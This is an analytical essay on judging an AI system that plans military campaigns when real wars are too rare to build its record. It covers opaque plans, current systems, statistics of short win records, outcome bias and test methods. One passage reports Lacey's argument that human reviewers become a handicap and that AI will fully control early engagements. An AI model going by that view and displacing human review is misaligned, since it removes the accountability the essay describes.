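# Establishing the track record of an AI strategist when wars are rare

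## What an AI strategist is and why its record is hard to build

An AI strategist is an AI system that proposes or chooses plans for whole military campaigns. A campaign is a series of battles and movements, usually lasting weeks or months, that a commander coordinates to reach one goal. The plan sets out which forces go where and in what order, how they get their supplies, and how the commander expects the enemy to respond. Most public debate about military AI is instead about systems that aim weapons, pick out targets or sort intelligence data.

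Before a government acts on such a plan, somebody has to judge whether it is likely to work. If officers wrote it, other officers can read their reasoning and argue with it. But an AI system may produce a plan whose reasoning nobody can follow. The government then has to rely mainly on the system's record, meaning how its earlier plans turned out, and wars are too rare to provide much of one. Armies have long had a similar problem judging their own generals, and they have developed substitutes for war, such as wargames, exercises and the study of old campaigns. Evaluators of an AI strategist start with the same substitutes.

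### How a staff makes a campaign plan

Military planners distinguish three levels of war. The tactical level covers single fights, such as the ambush of a supply convoy. At the operational level, commanders link fights into a campaign, such as one to cut the railways that feed an enemy front. The strategic level concerns the use of campaigns for political ends, including whether cutting those railways would bring the enemy government to negotiate and whether that would be worth the lives and resources spent. Good results at a lower level are weak evidence of good results at a higher one, because an army can win most of its fights in a campaign that achieves nothing. M.L.R. Smith, in Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026), defines strategy as a calculation relating means to political ends under "conditions of interaction and uncertainty". Interaction makes this calculation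 difficult because the enemy is also planning.

*The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) explains that commanders have staffs because one person cannot absorb changing intelligence, the state of friendly forces, the terrain and the supply limits while constantly having to make decisions. Each staff section is responsible for part of this information and keeps a "running estimate", its current judgement of that part, for the commander to use.

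*Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) divides planning into four steps. In mission analysis, the staff works out what the operation must achieve, with what resources and under what constraints. It then develops several candidate plans, called courses of action. Next it analyses them, partly by wargaming, in which players make decisions against an opponent under set rules, and an umpire, a rulebook or a computer model decides the result of each move (adjudication). The staff may also run simulations, which are computer models that calculate what happens when forces act, with or without human players. Finally, the commander chooses a course of action.

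At the same time, the staff assesses the ground and the enemy's capabilities to predict the enemy's most likely courses of action. Park and colleagues stress the importance of this prediction. A manoeuvre plan designed to counter the wrong enemy plan may miss its objective even if the rest of the staff's work was sound.

An AI system could take over work in all four steps. Park and colleagues propose a language model to interpret the higher headquarters' plan during mission analysis, and different wargaming models for units of different sizes when the staff develops its options. A human commander may still formally take the last step, but one who picks from three options that an AI system wrote, using a comparison that the same system produced, has decided rather little. The term "AI strategist" covers both proposing a plan and choosing one because the two are less distinct in practice than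 on paper.

### What reviewers can and cannot check

Auditing a plan means tracing the reasons for expecting it to succeed and testing each one. If the plan is opaque, reviewers can partly check whether it is feasible and legal, but they cannot follow why it should beat the opponent.

Suppose an AI system proposes a feint in the north, four days of apparent inactivity, and then a river crossing in the south. Logistics officers can check that the trucks can carry enough fuel, engineers can confirm that the bridging units will reach the river before the tanks, and lawyers can compare the target list with the law of war. The plan can pass all these checks and still fail, because it works only if the enemy commander sends the reserve north by the third day. The system may have based this prediction on a pattern across millions of simulated battles, stored as numerical weights that no one can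 read as an argument. It can produce a justification in plain English, but reviewers cannot be sure that the stated reasons are the ones that produced the plan.

Even the legal check of an opaque plan is incomplete. The law of war requires commanders to weigh expected harm to civilians against expected military advantage, and the estimate of that advantage depends on reasoning that nobody can follow.

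Rule-based planning software, which applies written doctrine and expert knowledge, does not have this problem because it is easy to interpret. Systems that learn to map data directly to output are faster and scale better, but Park and colleagues report that critics fault them for being hard to explain in a setting that demands accountability and a justification in doctrine. Park and colleagues propose combining the two approaches, which would help with the parts of a plan that doctrine covers. It is less clear that this would help with predictions of a particular enemy's behaviour if a learned model still makes those predictions.

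Commanders have never audited their staffs' work, and could not redo it themselves, but a human plan, unlike an AI's, has an officer who answers for each part. A general can ask the intelligence chief why the enemy reserve should move north, hear "because they did so twice last spring", and decide whether that is good enough. Richards and Arrington would keep this arrangement. They want AI to shrink the part of a headquarters that produces information, and to leave largely intact the part that coordinates the information and answers for it.

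Lacey (2026), in *Humanity's Last Order*, argues that armed forces will not be able to refuse plans they do not understand, which makes the opacity of those plans matter more. He expects AI to control the decisive early engagements of future wars entirely. He also expects any military that insists on keeping people in the loop to lose, because once one side plans faster than people can think, the other side's human reviewers become a handicap. His forecast is conditional on artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at every cognitive task. His present-day evidence comes from targeting, where software has made finding and striking targets many times faster, but that does not establish that a machine can design a campaign. The essay does explain why a government might one day feel pressed to execute a plan it could not audit, and would want to know beforehand how far to trust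 the system behind it.

### Planning systems in late 2026

None of the systems that US commands and NATO have publicly described is an AI strategist in the full sense, though several do parts of the job.

The closest project to an AI strategist is Thunderforge, run for the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit by Scale AI, with Microsoft and the defence firm Anduril. Its customers are the US commands for the Indo-Pacific and for Europe. When the unit announced the contract, Defense One (2025) quoted its list of purposes as "campaign development, theater-wide resource allocation, and strategic assessment". Campaign development is an AI strategist's work, so Thunderforge at least aims to do that work. Its first reported use was narrower. According to Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025), the Indo-Pacific command planned to use it to assess courses of action in the second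 half of that year's Pacific Sentry, an annual event in which headquarters staff face a simulated enemy.

The performance figure cited for Thunderforge comes from its vendor's marketing. Scale AI's advertisement *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster* promises a 36 per cent cut in "strategic and operational planning time". *Media Monitor* (2026), a news digest, repeats a narrower claim from the trade outlet Breaking Defense that planning teams finished mission analysis 36 per cent faster than control groups, with output of equal or better quality. Mission analysis is only the first of the four planning steps. The digest credits the test to "a leading defense research organization" without naming it. Until the test is published, the figure is best read as a claim about how quickly teams finish one stage.

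Better-documented numbers come from the US Air Force. Nellis Air Force Base reported that in a 2025 experiment called DASH 3, AI systems generated courses of action in under a minute, and the best of them reached 97 per cent "viability and tactical validity". People typically took around 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their options passed. This compares the best machine results with typical human ones. Richards and Arrington add that the winning tool's vendor had cleaned and reformatted the data before the software received the problem. They also report that one operator called the output an "80 percent solution" which experienced planners still had to finish.

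Richards and Arrington use "viable" to mean that a plan could work within limits such as fuel and the mix of forces. A reviewer can check those limits in any plan, even an opaque one. The experiment is good evidence that software can satisfy such constraints quickly, but it gives no evidence on whether the software's plans would beat an enemy who adapts. The task was also much smaller than planning a campaign, since people finished it in 19 minutes.

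NATO uses the Maven Smart System, made by the US company Palantir, which connects the alliance's command systems and can run AI models from different suppliers. NATO's Joint Warfare Centre reported in *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026) that the system reached "full technical operational capability" on 22 June 2026. Rozouvan's *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* (2026) confirms that date. Some accounts give August, when the centre republished the news, and Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle* still described the capability as "initial" on 30 November.

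The milestone means that Maven met the requirements of NATO's operational command and received security clearance for the alliance's classified network. Nobody had to show that headquarters using it made better decisions. In March, when the system was already installed at two headquarters, Vice Admiral James Morley of NATO's Norfolk command told Janes (2026) that "we are at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us". NATO describes Maven mainly as a way to share information and speed up decisions, and US forces used their own version to plan strikes in the 2026 war with Iran. In the exercise Steadfast Deterrence 2026, the Joint Warfare Centre also used Maven to automate the scripting of events and the opposing force's responses. An AI strategist would have to build its record in exercises of this kind, and in this one software was already supplying part of the enemy's behaviour.

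The official accounts focus mainly on speed. Richards and Arrington report that the Pentagon's Agent Network, launched in June 2026, turns intelligence into options for commanders "within seconds". U.S. Indo-Pacific Command's *USINDOPACOM AI Summit Focuses on Practical Integration* (2026) quotes a summary of the summit, which predicts victory for whichever side can "develop, deploy, and adapt algorithms fastest". Testers can measure speed in an afternoon, but they need a war, or a convincing substitute for one, to find out whether a campaign plan is good.

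An evaluator also cannot judge a system's abilities from the name given to the technology. In Lacey's essay, "superintelligence" means a model better than people at everything. If a government uses the word for AI in general, the word does not indicate what any particular system can do.

### Why the record is short

Armies had this problem before computers existed. In *The Use and Abuse of Military History*, a 1961 talk to officers, the British historian Michael Howard compared the professional soldier to a surgeon who practises on dummies throughout a career for one real operation. Howard had himself fought as an infantry officer in Italy. A hospital can judge its surgeons by how their patients fare, but an army has to judge whether an officer can command in war mostly from exercises.

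An AI strategist can rehearse in simulation millions of times, far more than any officer could in a lifetime, but the extra rehearsals don't make the simulation more like a real war. If a simulation makes enemy troops surrender too readily, every rehearsal repeats the error, and a system that learns from the rehearsals will learn to rely on it. A simulation therefore counts as evidence only after someone has checked it against the real world for the use in question.

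Human generals also have short records, but governments have other grounds for trusting them with armies. Superiors have watched a general work in smaller posts for decades, and people who think in broadly similar ways can question the general about a plan. They cannot question an AI strategist with an opaque plan in the same way, so governments have to rely on its record more than they would on a general's, even though its record is shorter.

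Past wars only partly make up for the shortage of new ones. *Michael Howard and the Historian's Craft* (Kitchen and Mitchell, 2022) describes Howard's warning in a lecture that historians "create order out of chaos", so that the campaigns officers study are tidier than the ones soldiers fought. Howard also held that the circumstances of the Italian campaign could never recur exactly. An AI strategist that does well on a written account of that campaign in 1943 has therefore been tested on a simplified version of a problem that no one will face again.

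The remaining sources of evidence all have weaknesses. The more realistic ones can usually be run less often. Outside critics need to see the results to weigh them, but an opponent who sees them can prepare. Large exercises, which rehearse with real forces in the field or at sea, are the hardest to hide. NATO (2026) itself publicised REPMUS 2026, a trial of uncrewed vessels off Portugal with more than 3,700 participants and representatives of 36 navies. The US military calls Pacific Sentry an exercise, but it is closer to a wargame because headquarters staff play it against a simulated enemy. Two other sources, historical replays and scored forecasts, need no forces. In a historical replay, a planner receives the information available before a past campaign, and evaluators judge the resulting plan. In a scored forecast, the system gives probabilities for coming events, and evaluators compare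 them with what happens.

| Source of evidence | How often it occurs | How realistic it is | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real campaigns | Rarely; often decades apart for a given country | Fully | The enemy and much of the world, though plans may stay secret for years |
| Limited operations, such as raids and single strikes | Irregularly, but more often than campaigns | Real enemy, small scale, short duration | The enemy, and often the press |
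| Exercises | Regularly, on a planned calendar | Real forces and weather; no real enemy and little real danger | Participants, allies and watching rivals |
| Wargames and simulations | Staff wargames perhaps yearly, like Pacific Sentry; computer runs by the thousand | Only as good as the rules, the models and the opposing players | The organisers and players, unless they publish |
| Historical replays | At will, from a limited stock of past campaigns | Real situations, but the historical enemy cannot respond to a new plan | The evaluators alone, if they wish |
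| Scored forecasts | Daily, if there are enough questions | Real events, but a test of prediction and not of planning | The evaluators alone, if they wish |

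## What a handful of real campaigns can show

Real campaigns are the only fully realistic test of an AI strategist, so an evaluator might begin by counting them. Suppose a government has followed one system's plans in three campaigns and won all three. The evaluator wants to estimate the system's success rate, meaning the share of similar campaigns it would win in the long run. An excellent system would probably win all three, but a mediocre one sometimes would too.

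### The arithmetic of a perfect record

If the true success rate is p and the campaigns are independent of each other, the chance of winning n campaigns out of n is pⁿ. This chance is 5 per cent when p is 0.05^(1/n), which statisticians call the one-sided 95 per cent lower confidence bound. For three wins the bound is 37 per cent. Three wins are therefore good evidence against any success rate below 37 per cent, but a system that loses more often than it wins could still have this record. Five straight wins raise the bound to 55 per cent.

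By the same formula, it takes 29 straight wins to show a success rate of at least 90 per cent, and 299 to show at least 99 per cent. A system that has lost once needs 46 campaigns, instead of 29, to show at least 90 per cent.

A government may only want to know whether the system beats some alternative. Suppose the alternative wins 50 per cent of the time and the AI strategist wins 70 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting even this large improvement, the evaluator would need about 47 campaigns, using a two-sided test with a 5 per cent false alarm rate. This assumes the 50 per cent is known. If it is the success rate of a human staff, which the evaluator must also estimate from campaigns, the test would need about 93 campaigns for the AI and 93 for the staff.

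To get the probability that the system is good, which a confidence bound does not give, the evaluator has to state a belief held before the first campaign (a prior) and update it with the results. A common prior is the Beta(a, b) distribution, which has a mean of a/(a+b) and works as if the evaluator had already seen a wins and b losses. After n straight wins the mean becomes (a+n)/(a+b+n). Beta(1,1) treats every success rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely, and three wins raise its mean from 50 to 80 per cent. Beta(5,5) describes a sceptic who thinks the rate is probably near 50 per cent and would be surprised if it were above 80. Three wins raise the sceptic's mean only to 62 per cent.

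| Straight wins | 95% lower bound on success rate | Mean estimate from Beta(1,1) | Mean estimate from Beta(5,5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 67% | 55% |
| 3 | 37% | 80% | 62% |
| 5 | 55% | 86% | 67% |
| 10 | 74% | 92% | 75% |
| 29 | 90% | 97% | 87% |
| 299 | 99% | 99.7% | 98% |

With three wins, the choice of prior moves the estimate by 18 percentage points, and the evaluator made that choice before seeing any results. The two estimates converge only when the record is far longer than any real one is likely to be. Even under the more generous prior, Beta(1,1), a system that has won three campaigns in a row has only a 57 per cent chance of winning all of the next three.

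Some failures, such as the loss of a whole army or an escalation to nuclear weapons, matter much more than an ordinary defeat, and the evaluator should count them separately. If no such disaster has occurred in n campaigns, the 95 per cent upper bound on the disaster rate is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. After 30 campaigns without a disaster, the true rate could still be about one in ten. The rule overstates the bound for very short records. After five campaigns it gives 60 per cent, while the exact figure is 45 per cent. Either figure is far above what a government would accept. Showing that disasters happen in fewer than one campaign in a hundred would take about 300 campaigns without one.

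### How many wars there are to count

The Correlates of War project, whose data many political scientists use, lists 95 wars between states from 1816 to 2007, or about one every two years worldwide. An AI strategist that planned for one side in all of them and always won would have needed nearly 60 years to collect 29 wins. Even the results on the list are open to dispute. *A Revised Look at Interstate Wars, 1816–2007* (Stam, Reiter and Horowitz, 2014) reapplied the project's own rules and found that more than 30 per cent of the wars needed a correction to at least one key entry, such as who started the war, who took part or who won.

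The recent rise in conflicts between states helps an evaluator less than it seems to. According to Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026), a summary of its conflict data programme, the number of these conflicts rose from two in 2023 to eight in 2025, the most since its records began in 1946. But the programme counts a conflict in every year that it is active, so the war between Russia and Ukraine is counted again each year. Many conflicts are also small. Of the 65 in 2025 that involved at least one state, most of them inside a single country, only 13 reached the 1,000 battle deaths in a year that the programme requires for a war.

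An evaluator could get a larger sample by counting campaigns instead of wars, since a long war contains several. But campaigns in the same war share the same armies, allies, industries and often the same enemy commander. One side may win four in a row because the enemy's supply system is collapsing. Statisticians account for this with an effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would be equivalent to a set of related ones. If every pair of n results has correlation r, the effective sample size is n/(1 + (n − 1)r). Ten campaigns with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones. A hundred would be equivalent to just under two, because the effective sample size can never exceed 1/r. Nobody knows the right correlation for campaigns, but it would have to be close to zero for one long war to supply much of a record.

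The stronger side also tends to win, regardless of who does the planning. In *On the Production of Victory*, Rotte and Schmidt (2002) treated victory in battles from 1600 to 1973 like a factory's output, with troop numbers and other material and human factors as the inputs. They focused on superior numbers, and their results went against the emphasis on technology in other work of the time. An evaluator needs an estimate like this to work out how often an ordinary staff would have won with the same forces.

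Suppose a great power would win 80 per cent of its campaigns with ordinary plans and 90 per cent with excellent ones. Five straight wins are then only 1.8 times as likely with excellent plans as with ordinary ones. In an evenly matched contest, where ordinary plans win 50 per cent of the time and good ones 70, the same five wins would be 5.4 times as likely with the good plans. Distinguishing a 90 per cent win rate from an 80 per cent one takes about 108 campaigns, more than twice as many as distinguishing 70 from 50. The countries most able to build an AI strategist are likely to be strong ones, so their victories will often be weaker evidence that its plans were good.

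Governments also choose many of their wars. A cautious government attacks only when it expects to win, which removes some of the hardest cases from the record, and its enemies may give way without a fight when they expect to lose. If the AI strategist advises on whether to fight, it affects which campaigns enter its own record. It may deserve credit for advising against a hopeless war, but a count of wins and losses will not show this. The record shows how the system does in wars its government wanted, and could be a poor guide to a war that an enemy starts at a time it chooses.

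### The lucky general

Human generals have the same problem with short records. In a story from the Second World War, the physicist Enrico Fermi asked General Leslie Groves, the head of the American atomic bomb project, how many generals were great. Groves said about three in a hundred, and defined a great general as one who had won five major battles in a row. Fermi replied that if the two sides are roughly equal, the chance of five straight wins is one in 32, or about three in a hundred, so luck alone would produce as many great generals as Groves had counted.

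The story is poorly sourced. The usual wording comes from *Out of the Crisis*, a 1986 book by the management writer W. Edwards Deming, who credited it to the military historian John Keegan. Hunter reprints the passage in *Is the Result Due to Mathematical Probability or Individual Merit?* The passage is itself second-hand, since it opens with "there is a story". Carl Sagan told it differently in *The Demon-Haunted World*. In the extract that *How a scientist thinks* (2016) reproduces, Fermi is talking to unnamed senior officers, who settle on "a few percent". The conversation may never have happened in this form, but the calculation is correct.

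The confidence bound, which excludes a success rate of 50 per cent after five straight wins, applies to a general whom the evaluator picked before the battles. Groves was picking out the winners afterwards, from a large group, so Fermi's point does not contradict the bound. A government could make the same mistake as Groves if it surveyed 20 AI strategists and bought the one with five wins and no losses. Even if all 20 had only even odds in each campaign, there would be a 47 per cent chance that at least one had that record.

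Fermi showed that luck could explain the number of great generals, but not that it does. Testing this requires comparing a whole set of records with the pattern that luck would produce. *Theory of aces*, by Simkin and Roychowdhury, does this for German fighter pilots of the First World War, who had far more recorded fights than any general has campaigns. The 2,894 pilots had 6,759 credited victories and 810 defeats, so they lost about 11 per cent of their recorded fights. If all the pilots had been equally good, there would have been a 29 per cent chance of at least one reaching 80 victories, the total achieved by the most successful pilot, Manfred von Richthofen.

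The pilots were not equally good. They lost about 25 per cent of first fights but only 7 per cent of fifth fights, which suggests that weaker pilots died early or that the survivors learned. Simkin and Roychowdhury assumed that no pilot improved with practice and estimated how much skill must have varied to produce this pattern. They put Richthofen's most likely rate of defeat at 2.5 per cent and estimated that about 27 per cent of all pilots were at least that good. Even 80 victories, then, could not clearly separate the most famous pilot of the war from the top quarter of his colleagues. Some of the victory counts are unreliable, because the air force sometimes credited several pilots with the same aircraft.

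Researchers have had some success measuring the effect of army commanders, mostly junior ones. *Frontline Leadership*, a study of the American Civil War, uses records of 2.2 million Union soldiers to follow captains and their companies of about 100 men from week to week.

One study estimates each captain's quality from weeks without combat, then looks at what happened in battle. Fewer men deserted under the better captains, and changes of captain that were close to random suggest the captains caused the difference. The University of Warwick's *What makes an effective leader?* adds that others often recognised good captains' ability only after the war, and that these captains were more likely to die in battle. The best leaders therefore tended to have shorter records.

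This method works because there were many captains, their companies were similar, and new data arrived every week. It also measures desertion, which is much easier to link to a captain than victory is to a general. There is far less data on generals. We Are The Mighty, a military news site, describes a statistical ranking by the data scientist Ethan Arsht that covers 6,619 generals but only 3,580 battles. If each side had one commander, that averages about 1.1 battles per general.

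Historians and analysts disagree about how much commanders affect the outcomes of wars. Nolan (2019), in *Do Generals Matter?*, concludes that generals matter far less than people usually believe. A discussion on The Dupuy Institute's *Command and Combat Effectiveness* (2017) suggests that most commanders fall in a broad middle group and that command may make a visible difference only at the extremes. It also notes that the effect of commanders and their staffs is hard to separate from that of the officers and sergeants under them. Subordinates would also carry out an AI strategist's plan, so its effect would be equally hard to isolate.

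### Peacetime selection and the submarine captains of 1942

Because a single commander's record is so short, it is fairer to compare an AI strategist with the process that selects commanders. Armed forces choose most commanders in peacetime, and a war then tests many of those choices at once. This happened to the US submarine force after the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941.

Clay Blair's 1975 history *Silent Victory* estimated that the Navy removed about 40 of 135 captains in 1942, mostly for poor results. Later writers often took this as proof that the Navy had promoted the wrong people in peacetime. In *The First Skipper Problem*, Junge checked the patrol records and could confirm only 29 removals among 131 captains, or 22 per cent. Fourteen of the 29 lost their commands for poor patrols, ten for physical or mental health reasons, three reportedly for bad planning or bad luck, and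 two for unrecorded reasons. On this count, superiors judged that about one captain in nine had failed at the main task.

Some of those judgements were probably wrong. Five of the 14 later commanded submarines again. A superior removed Dudley Morton from the *Dolphin* in 1942 because of the state of the boat. Morton took over the *Wahoo* a few months later and finished third in the postwar count of sinkings. His predecessor on the *Wahoo* lost the command for a lack of aggression on a patrol that also earned him a medal.

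The superiors were working from very small samples. In the first year or so of the war, only 64 of almost 200 patrols produced a confirmed sinking. If every patrol had the same chance of success, a captain would have had two patrols in a row without a sinking about 46 per cent of the time. Junge argues that the early results had many causes besides the captains, and that replacing captains did little to improve the odds.

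The US Army's experience was similar. Rawson (2011) found that the army's mix of efficiency ratings and personal networks had a 75 per cent success rate in choosing commanders for the divisions that were to fight in Normandy. Both cases suggest that peacetime selection works reasonably well but gets a substantial minority of choices wrong, and that armed forces discover these mistakes only in war.

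Asking an AI strategist for 29 straight wins would therefore set a standard that no human commander has had to meet. There is still a reason to ask more of it than of one new captain. The Navy had 131 captains with different strengths and weaknesses, and it could replace the ones who failed. If every headquarters uses the same AI strategist, a mistake at one is likely to be repeated at the others.

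### What testers of software and cars found

Engineers faced the same problem when they tried to show that aircraft software was safe. Butler and Finelli's 1993 paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considers a system that must fail no more than once in a billion ten-hour flights. A single copy would have to run for about 1.14 million years before testers could expect one failure, and 10,000 copies running at once would still take 114 years. Tracking how quickly programmers find and fix faults did not shorten the testing enough, because the last few faults appear so rarely. For one program, finding the last fault that had to be removed would have taken about 340,000 years.

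Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian methods. They showed that if an observer with no prior knowledge of a system watches it run without failure for some period, there is only a 50:50 chance that it will run without failure for another period as long. More confidence than that requires other evidence, such as experience with very similar systems. They also found that a development method that has succeeded n times out of n has a probability of (n+1)/(n+2) of succeeding the next time, the same result as the Beta(1,1) prior gives for campaigns.

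Self-driving cars present a less extreme version of the problem, because a company can gather evidence faster by putting more cars on the road, while no government would start extra wars to test its planning software. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied the formula for a perfect record to miles instead of campaigns. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that self-driving cars were no worse, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take a fleet of 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night. Estimating their death rate to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles.

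Later researchers objected that Kalra and Paddock had ignored everything engineers know about a car before it reaches the road. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) proposed conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only a limited prior belief and assumes the least favourable case for whatever it leaves open. They found that prior knowledge can help substantially if the car's design justifies strong expectations of safety.

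The same method applies to campaigns. Suppose an evaluator is 50 per cent confident that an AI strategist wins at least 95 per cent of the time, and wants to claim that it wins at least 80 per cent. In the least favourable case, the rest of the evaluator's belief is in a win rate just below 80 per cent. Five straight wins then raise confidence in the claim from 50 to 70 per cent. An evaluator who started at 80 per cent would reach 90, and one who started at 20 would reach only 37. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 post to a system safety mailing list by one of the researchers behind this work, acknowledges that strong claims remain hard to prove and that the resulting confidence depends heavily on the evaluator's initial confidence. That initial confidence is difficult to justify when the plan is opaque.

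A count of successes and failures can also mislead. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied software that must raise an alarm when driving becomes unsafe. It can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a real danger. They found that records that don't distinguish these failures can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously. Campaign records have the same weakness if they list only wins and losses. An orderly retreat and the destruction of an army both count as one defeat, although a government would want to know which to expect.

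The enormous test times that Butler and Finelli calculated apply to systems that make many decisions every second. For a system that receives one input a month, and that testers can check in a tenth of a second per input, they calculated that 16 days of testing would be enough. This is more encouraging for an AI strategist, which also makes few decisions and could be tested on a great many invented wars in a fast simulation. But Butler and Finelli warned that systems that receive inputs less often usually take longer to run, and that testers need time to work out whether each answer was right.

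Computers have since become much faster, and *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) accepted that very long simulated tests had become feasible. It argued that the main doubt then shifts to the test equipment, including whatever checks the answers. For an AI strategist, that equipment is a model of war, which has to predict how an enemy would respond to a plan nobody has tried.

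## Judging the plan apart from the result

An evaluator who cannot collect more campaigns can try to learn more from each one. A storm or an enemy blunder can make a good plan lose or a bad one win. The evaluator could therefore judge a plan by what its author could have known at the time, or estimate how much of the result was luck and subtract it, though both are harder if the plan is opaque.

### Why results mislead

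In his early nineteenth-century treatise *On War*, the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz argued that a critic who praises or blames a commander should consider only what the commander knew and, above all, ignore the result. He thought critics could approach this standard but never reach it, because they lack some of what the commander knew and can't judge earlier events without being influenced by how the campaign ended.

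Clausewitz's main example was Napoleon's invasion of Russia in 1812, which depended on Tsar Alexander making peace after Moscow fell. Alexander refused. Clausewitz thought that Napoleon's victories of 1805, 1807 and 1809 had rested on the same gamble, and would probably have ended in similar disasters if the defeated rulers had held out. He would not conclude from 1812 that the earlier campaigns had been reckless, because nobody can trace exactly why each ruler gave in. But he thought it fair to say that Napoleon had judged his opponents correctly three times and wrongly once. He admitted that this was judgement by result, and allowed it only for questions that the critic could not settle by reasoning.

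In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) measured how much results affect people who are trying to ignore them. In their first experiment, 20 students rated medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician went ahead with a heart operation that kills 8 per cent of patients. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the patient lived and −0.05 when the patient died. Across seven such pairs of cases, a good outcome raised the average rating by 0.70 points. When the experimenters asked eight of the students whether outcomes ought to count, seven said no, but those seven still showed the bias.

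The students might have suspected that the physician knew something they did not. A later experiment therefore used bets settled by a fair roulette wheel, and 40 people rated the decisions from −30 to 30. A man's decision to give up a certain $200 for an 80 per cent chance of $300 scored 7.5 on average if he won and −6.5 if he lost. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated the first experiment with 692 online participants, under a plan registered in advance, and found the effect again.

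It is sometimes reasonable to judge a decision partly by its result. Baron and Hershey point out that if the decider had information the judge lacks, a bad result is a fair clue that the decision was bad. The evaluator of an opaque plan is in a similar position. The system may have found a real pattern in the enemy's behaviour or been misled by noise, and the result is one of the few clues the evaluator has for telling which happened. The evaluator therefore needs the result, but can keep it from influencing the reviewers by collecting their ratings before the campaign starts.

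Some critics doubt that anyone can judge strategy at all. In *Is Strategy an Illusion?* (2000), Betts answered ten critiques of the idea that strategy is practicable. One is that observers confuse what they know about how a choice turned out with what the strategist could have known beforehand, and so mistake luck for genius. Betts defended strategy but still rated the prospects of carrying out a particular strategy successfully as "weak at best". In *Strategy Is Only Partly an Illusion*, Friedman and Zeckhauser reply that researchers can objectively assess at least one part of competence in foreign policy, which they call "relative foresight". Foresight is easier to score than a whole strategy because an evaluator can compare a prediction with what happened.

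### Checks that do not need the reasoning

Reviewers can check whether an opaque plan is feasible. The US Air Force scored software on this in its 2025 Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) experiments. In the second experiment, that summer, seven teams had two weeks to build tools that matched weapons to targets. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reported that two vendors each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, with accuracy "on par with human performance". In one case, one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90 per cent.

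Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the programme, was less positive. He told reporters that staff had produced three options in about 16 minutes and the software had produced ten in roughly eight seconds, but that some of the software's options would not have worked. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) describes the errors as subtle, such as failing to choose the right sensor for the weather. A reviewer has to know both the sensor and the forecast to catch such an error, so even checking whether a plan is feasible depends on what the reviewer knows.

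In the third experiment, that September, the best tool scored 97 per cent and people scored 48. Neither Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, which is the Air Force's own account, nor Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) explains who rated the options, how many they rated, what criteria they used, or whether they knew which options came from software. Without these details, outsiders cannot tell how much of the gap reflects better plans.

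The conditions also lowered the human score. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the programme, told Breaking Defense that the organisers deliberately gave the operators unfamiliar problems and a tight one-hour limit. One participant was an airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, including tables of how likely each missile or jammer was to defeat a given target. The people forgot parts of it, unlike the best software. An experienced staff working on a familiar problem would probably have scored well above 48 per cent.

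Writing options is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for producing an executable plan, and Ohlund considered none of the tools ready for operational use. Henley adds that the simulation could not fully represent weather, so organisers introduced effects such as airfield closures by hand. *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) describes a later experiment in the series, in which a Space Force officer led a mixed crew while researchers measured the operators' workload.

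An evaluator learns more from a comparison with a stronger baseline. Clausewitz held that a critic cannot fairly condemn a method until he has pointed out a better one. The evaluator can apply this rule by giving a competent staff the same information and deadline as the AI strategist, then running both plans through the same simulated weather and enemy moves so that neither benefits from easier conditions. This comparison also reflects the government's actual choice between the AI's plan and the one its own officers would otherwise use.

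If commanders execute the plan, the evaluator can check its intermediate results. In the earlier example, the plan for the river crossing depends on a feint drawing the enemy reserve north by the third day. If the reserve stays in the south and the crossing succeeds anyway, it succeeded for a reason the system did not predict. If the reserve goes north but the crossing fails because the bridges break, the system's prediction about the reserve, which nobody could audit, was still correct. A campaign may contain dozens of such steps, although they are not independent.

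Intermediate successes can still add up to a bad campaign, and an evaluator who looks only at immediate aims would miss this. Clausewitz's example is Napoleon's advance from Italy towards Austria in 1797. Judged by its immediate aim, the advance was a clear success, because the outnumbered Archduke Charles gave up the Alpine passes. But the French government knew that its armies on the Rhine could not move for six weeks. The Austrians could have used that time to bring troops from the Rhine and destroy Napoleon's army, so the advance now looked extremely hazardous. It looked better again to a critic who also knew that Austria had no reserves in front of Vienna and might make peace to save the city.

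### What blind ratings measure

Experts can also rate human and machine plans without knowing which is which. Kott, Budd and colleagues (2016) describe an unusually careful test of this kind in *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations*. They tested CADET, a tool they built for the US Army around 2000. It took a commander's outline of an attack and filled in the detailed tasks, timings, routes and expected losses.

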